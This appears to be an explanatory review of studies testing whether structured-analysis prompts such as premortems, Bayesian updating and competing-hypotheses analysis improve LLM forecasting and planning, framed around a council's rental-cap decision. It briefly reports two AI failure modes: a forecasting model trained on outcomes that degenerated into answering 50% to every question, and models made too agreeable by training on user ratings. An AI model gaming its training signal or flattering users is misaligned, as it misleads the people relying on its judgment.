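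Premortems could still help, even though the gain was not significant. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.019 to +0.003 for the premortem prompt's effect, before any correction for the number of prompts tested. The better end of that range would be almost as large as the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on Bench to the Future 2.

The test also did not suit a premortem well. The models had to imagine looking back from a year ahead, but the questions resolved within weeks. They imagined both that the event had happened and that it had not, whereas an ordinary premortem assumes only failure. Many questions left little to reason about, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week, and the models did no research, so they had hardly any evidence for a premortem to help them weigh. Their average scores of 0.208 to 0.227 were only a little better than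 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

The harm from the Bayesian prompt is clearer. It is also more surprising, because brief training in Bayes' rule made analysts more consistent. The prompt made models' forecasts bolder, averaging 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. This may explain the harm, but step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts bolder, by about four points, without making them less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without estimating the probabilities well. Multiplying several poor estimates can give a confident wrong answer.

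### Longer prompts and newer models

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions. They also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering. The best prompt combined base rates, pros and cons, a premortem and other scenarios. It improved the score by 0.009, which was again not significant. A prompt that combined only scenarios with a premortem made the score 0.004 worse.

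The researchers had built the combinations from instructions that did well in the first study. Both studies used the same questions, so any luck in the first should have made the combinations look better than they were. Their failure is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large effect. The only prompt with a significant effect made forecasts worse, by 0.023. It was written by superforecasters and had the model give new odds after assuming that each of two or three related statements was true. The results for the reasoning models were similar.

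All six models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best. Results for newer models are also mixed. In Bench to the Future 2, Liptay and colleagues compared their short prompt with an elaborate one that included forecasting tips. Opus 4.6, which did its own research, scored 0.131 with either prompt (lower is better). When the researchers supplied summaries of the evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 with a simple prompt and 0.129 with the elaborate one. This gain of 0.012 was statistically significant and slightly larger than the 0.009 gain from replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

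A good prompt may therefore help a model more when it has to judge a fixed set of evidence than when it can search for evidence itself. But the two comparisons also used different models, so Gemini may just respond better to such prompts than Opus does.

In the study closest to the council's problem, Vivalt asked models to predict the effects of policies and programmes. One prompt had the models consider earlier research as a reference class, and another had them consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither improved accuracy consistently across models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* reports that searching for better prompts automatically, with an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly altered prompts and kept the best, also barely changed performance.

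Some older results did show a large benefit from structured prompts. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), which used GPT-3.5, found that instructions to reason step by step and then reflect greatly improved predictions of the return on loans. Current reasoning models do much of this without being told, which may be why the same instructions now help so little.

### Twelve techniques from intelligence analysis

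Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested whole procedures. Their benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases built from research papers, company filings, reports on computer failures, and accident investigations. The researchers removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating, with supporting evidence or a plan for testing them.

Each model answered both directly and after choosing a sequence of techniques from a library of 12, adapted from a handbook by Pherson and Heuer. The library included analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming, devil's advocacy, an assumptions check and a premortem, in which the model assumed that its leading hypothesis was wrong and looked for the mistake. Another model then compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings like those used in chess.

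The average change in score across the 15 models was almost zero, but the techniques' effect varied widely. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 and fell from third place to ninth among 31 entries. When the models answered directly, 337 points separated the best from the worst. Stronger models were no more or less likely to benefit than weaker ones.

The published ratings have a pattern that that average doesn't show. Each answer in the scientific fields had to contain a single hypothesis, while answers in the other fields could contain any number.

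| Field | Hypotheses per answer | Average change in rating | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | One | −34 | 2 of 15 |
| Social science | One | −25 | 4 of 15 |
| Machine learning | One | −17 | 5 of 15 |
| Computer failures | Several | +13 | 10 of 15 |
| Financial analysis | Several | +24 | 11 of 15 |
| Accident investigation | Several | +38 | 12 of 15 |

So the techniques may be more useful for producing a list than for choosing one answer, which would suit a council that wants to know everything that might go wrong. But the fields also differ in other ways. Accident reports, for example, are full of timelines and safeguards, the kind of material analysts designed these techniques for.

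Zhong and colleagues also found that the techniques can make a list worse. In several of the records they inspected, a model generated many ideas in the intermediate steps but submitted an overly narrow set. With the rental cap, a model might list fires in illegal basements while brainstorming, then drop them after using ACH to rank the possibilities as if only one could be true. A safer procedure would keep every distinct idea in the final answer and attach a probability to each.

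This narrowing cannot fully explain the losses. Opus 4.6 lost 129 points in social science and 99 in machine learning, where it had to give one hypothesis either way, but no more than 18 in any field that allowed several.

It's also unclear from the ratings which technique helped or hurt, because each model chose its own sequence. The researchers didn't test the same number of extra steps without the techniques, so Kimi's gain might come from more computation. Most importantly, the ratings measure how good the hypotheses seemed, not whether they were right. The judge's overall ranking of models closely matched human experts' ranking, but experts can also prefer a convincing explanation to a correct one. The judge's instructions favoured a few well-supported hypotheses over many speculative ones, so a model might be rated lower for mentioning an unlikely but serious danger. The hypotheses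 mostly explained existing evidence, whereas the council needs to know what will happen next.

### Premortems and the most accurate forecaster

Bench to the Future 2 seems to offer better evidence for premortems, because it scores forecasts against real outcomes. Liptay and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each forecast's explanation and rank ten habits of good forecasters by prominence. One habit was the premortem, which here meant considering why the forecast might be wrong. It ranked in the top three in 38% of the combined forecaster's explanations, compared with 9.5% for Opus 4.6, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.3% for Gemini. Other points of view were also much more prominent in the combined forecaster's explanations.

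However, the researchers designed a structure for the combined forecaster's explanations and let the single agents write freely. If a template has a place for reasons the forecast could be wrong, premortems will look prominent whether or not they affect the probability. The ranking also left less room for other habits in the single agents' top three, because searching for information took one of those places in 84% to 97% of their explanations.

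Single agents that paid more attention to premortems were not reliably more accurate, since GPT-5.4 gave them more prominence than Gemini but forecast worse. The combined forecaster had several other advantages, including repeated runs and corrected probabilities. To find out whether premortems contributed to its accuracy, researchers would have to rerun it with only that step removed.

### Catching delayed failures in a plan

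*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) scored the consequences of models' plans under different prompts. Six models wrote instructions for a robot to cook 100 dishes in a simulated kitchen. A program carried out each plan and looked for delayed failures, which do not stop the robot at the time. For example, if the robot cuts raw chicken and then salad vegetables on the same board, every step works but the salad is unsafe.

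The researchers tried two ways to prevent this. In one, the model reviewed its finished plan against a checklist. In the other, it predicted the effect of each action before committing to it, looked for hazards and changed the action if necessary. The table shows the average number of delayed failures per plan.

| Model | No extra instruction | Review of the finished plan | Check before each action |
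|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.32 |

Prompting models to check each action cut delayed failures by about 70% for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and it helped every model. Prompting them to review the finished plan worked about as well for those two, but it did little for Llama and DeepSeek and made Gemini's plans worse. These effects are far larger than any in the forecasting studies.

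A further test with GPT-5.4 helps explain why. The model still made 1.13 delayed failures per plan when it only tracked how each action changed the kitchen, compared with 0.55 when it only checked for safety hazards. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking for harm, and predicting what an action would do was not enough. The model seems to have had the relevant knowledge already. The review checklist named food and appliance safety, which the program scored, so it depended on someone knowing roughly what could go wrong, as did the reminder about environmental harm.

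Two methods that let GPT-5.4 see the state of the kitchen after each step nearly eliminated impossible actions, such as picking up an egg with full hands, but still left more than 1.9 delayed failures per plan. A council that tracked only the number of listings after passing the cap could similarly mistake a fall in listings for success while owners continued to let without a licence.

The result is good evidence that prompts can make models notice predictable side effects of their own plans, but weak evidence that they can make models anticipate what property owners will do. The kitchen has fixed rules, and nobody in it reacts to the robot.

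### Asking a model what its forecast depends on

Analysts also check the assumptions behind a conclusion, and a user may want to ask a model for its assumptions before relying on its advice. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify these assumptions in advance. They defined a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion.

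The researchers used 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions. For each game, a model made nine forecasts, and comparing every pair showed where they disagreed. The same model also predicted these cruxes without seeing the forecasts. After the researchers grouped cruxes that meant the same thing, only 13% of the groups contained both a predicted crux and a real one, compared with 39% if the labels were shuffled at random. On the Metaculus questions, the overlap was 40%, against 71% by chance.

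One question was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. Without seeing the forecasts, the model named the airline's cash reserves as the reason they differed. But if the forecasts all rest on the same assumption about cash, they may differ because of something else, such as the weight given to a rival's recent bankruptcy.

This definition leaves out assumptions that every forecast shares, and those can matter most. If all the forecasts wrongly assume that the city has enough inspectors, the number of inspectors does not count as a crux, even though the advice depends on it. Reber and colleagues also tested mostly small models and did not measure accuracy. Their result still suggests that the council would learn more about where a model is unsure by asking for the whole recommendation several times and comparing the answers than by asking it to list its uncertainties. Reading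 a single forecast came closer to the actual list of cruxes than asking in advance did, but it missed many of them.

### Which human weaknesses models share

The techniques may work differently in models partly because people and models fail for different reasons. A model does not get tired while filling in a long matrix. In a meeting, a premortem gives junior staff permission to criticise the boss's plan. A model has no career to protect, but training on users' ratings can make it too agreeable, and a prompt that tells it to assume the plan has failed might counteract that. The studies of forecasting prompts could not test this because their questions didn't involve a plan that the user hoped to hear praised.

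Limits on a model's computation and answer length are roughly like time pressure on a person. When users asked for short answers, models gave far fewer warnings about environmental harm. A longer procedure might help in such cases just by making room for the warnings.

A model can reread everything in its prompt, so it doesn't need the ACH matrix as a memory aid. It may still overlook what matters, as when agents recognised fewer risks in a full record than in a short summary. Models can also discount evidence that conflicts with their main story, which resembles confirmation bias in people. Opus 4.6 did this in its forecast about the Nigerian strike, and a step requiring it to account for every piece of contrary evidence might have caught this.

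People and models differ more clearly in how they use base rates. People often neglect them, as did most of the British analysts who used ACH. But the experts who reviewed Opus 4.6's bad forecasts for Liptay and colleagues found that it sometimes relied on base rates too strictly, even after something had disrupted the process behind them, as with the Brazilian recycling bill. It also sometimes reached a very good forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one. Telling a model to start from the base rate could make both errors worse.

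### Averaging, recalibration and training

Bench to the Future 2 allows a rough comparison of prompting with other ways to improve a forecast. The last row is the combined forecaster's advantage over Opus 4.6.

| Change | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Elaborate prompt for Opus 4.6, which did its own research | 0.000 |
| Elaborate prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with research supplied | 0.012 |
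| Opus 4.6 doing its own research instead of reading summaries | 0.022 |
| Average of four agents, compared with the best one | 0.005 |
| Perfect recalibration of Opus 4.6 | At most 0.005 |
| Several methods combined | 0.011 |

The gain from averaging looks modest here partly because the comparison is with the best of the four agents (two runs of Opus 4.6 and one each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4). The four agents' scores average about 0.138, and their combined forecast scored 0.125. Part of this gain is mathematically guaranteed, because the average Brier score of several forecasts equals the score of their mean plus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose two models put the chance of widespread unlicensed letting at 40% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors average 0.20 (0.36 and 0.04), while the squared error of their mean forecast, 60%, is 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the figures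 are 0.40 and 0.36, so the gain is 0.04 either way.

Averaging the models' forecasts is guaranteed to do at least as well as a typical forecast, and no prompt comes with such a guarantee. But a council that knows which model is best may do better by using that model alone, and averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the models share.

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities using its past record. If events that a model gives an 80% chance happen only 70% of the time, the council should read its 80% as 70%. Recalibration can improve a model's score by at most its calibration error, which was 0.005 for Opus 4.6 and 0.012 for Gemini with the supplied research. A perfect correction could thus have improved Gemini's score as much as the elaborate prompt did. Liptay and colleagues included recalibration in their combined forecaster but did not report its effect separately.

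Training can change what a model does without a reminder, but it can also go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* describes one attempt in which models trained only on whether events happened ended up answering 50% to every question. This is probably because a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Training on richer examples has worked better. In the test of predicting whom AI policies would affect, a small model trained on earlier policies clearly beat larger models that were only given examples in their prompts.

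Recalibration and this kind of training both need many past cases with known results, which are scarce for rental caps. Averaging needs no past results, so the council could use it immediately. The council would first have to combine the lists from different runs, because it can average probabilities only for consequences that at least one run has named. More runs tend to produce more ideas. In the basketball forecasts, the typical number of distinct cruxes rose from 4 with two runs to 28 with nine, and was still growing.
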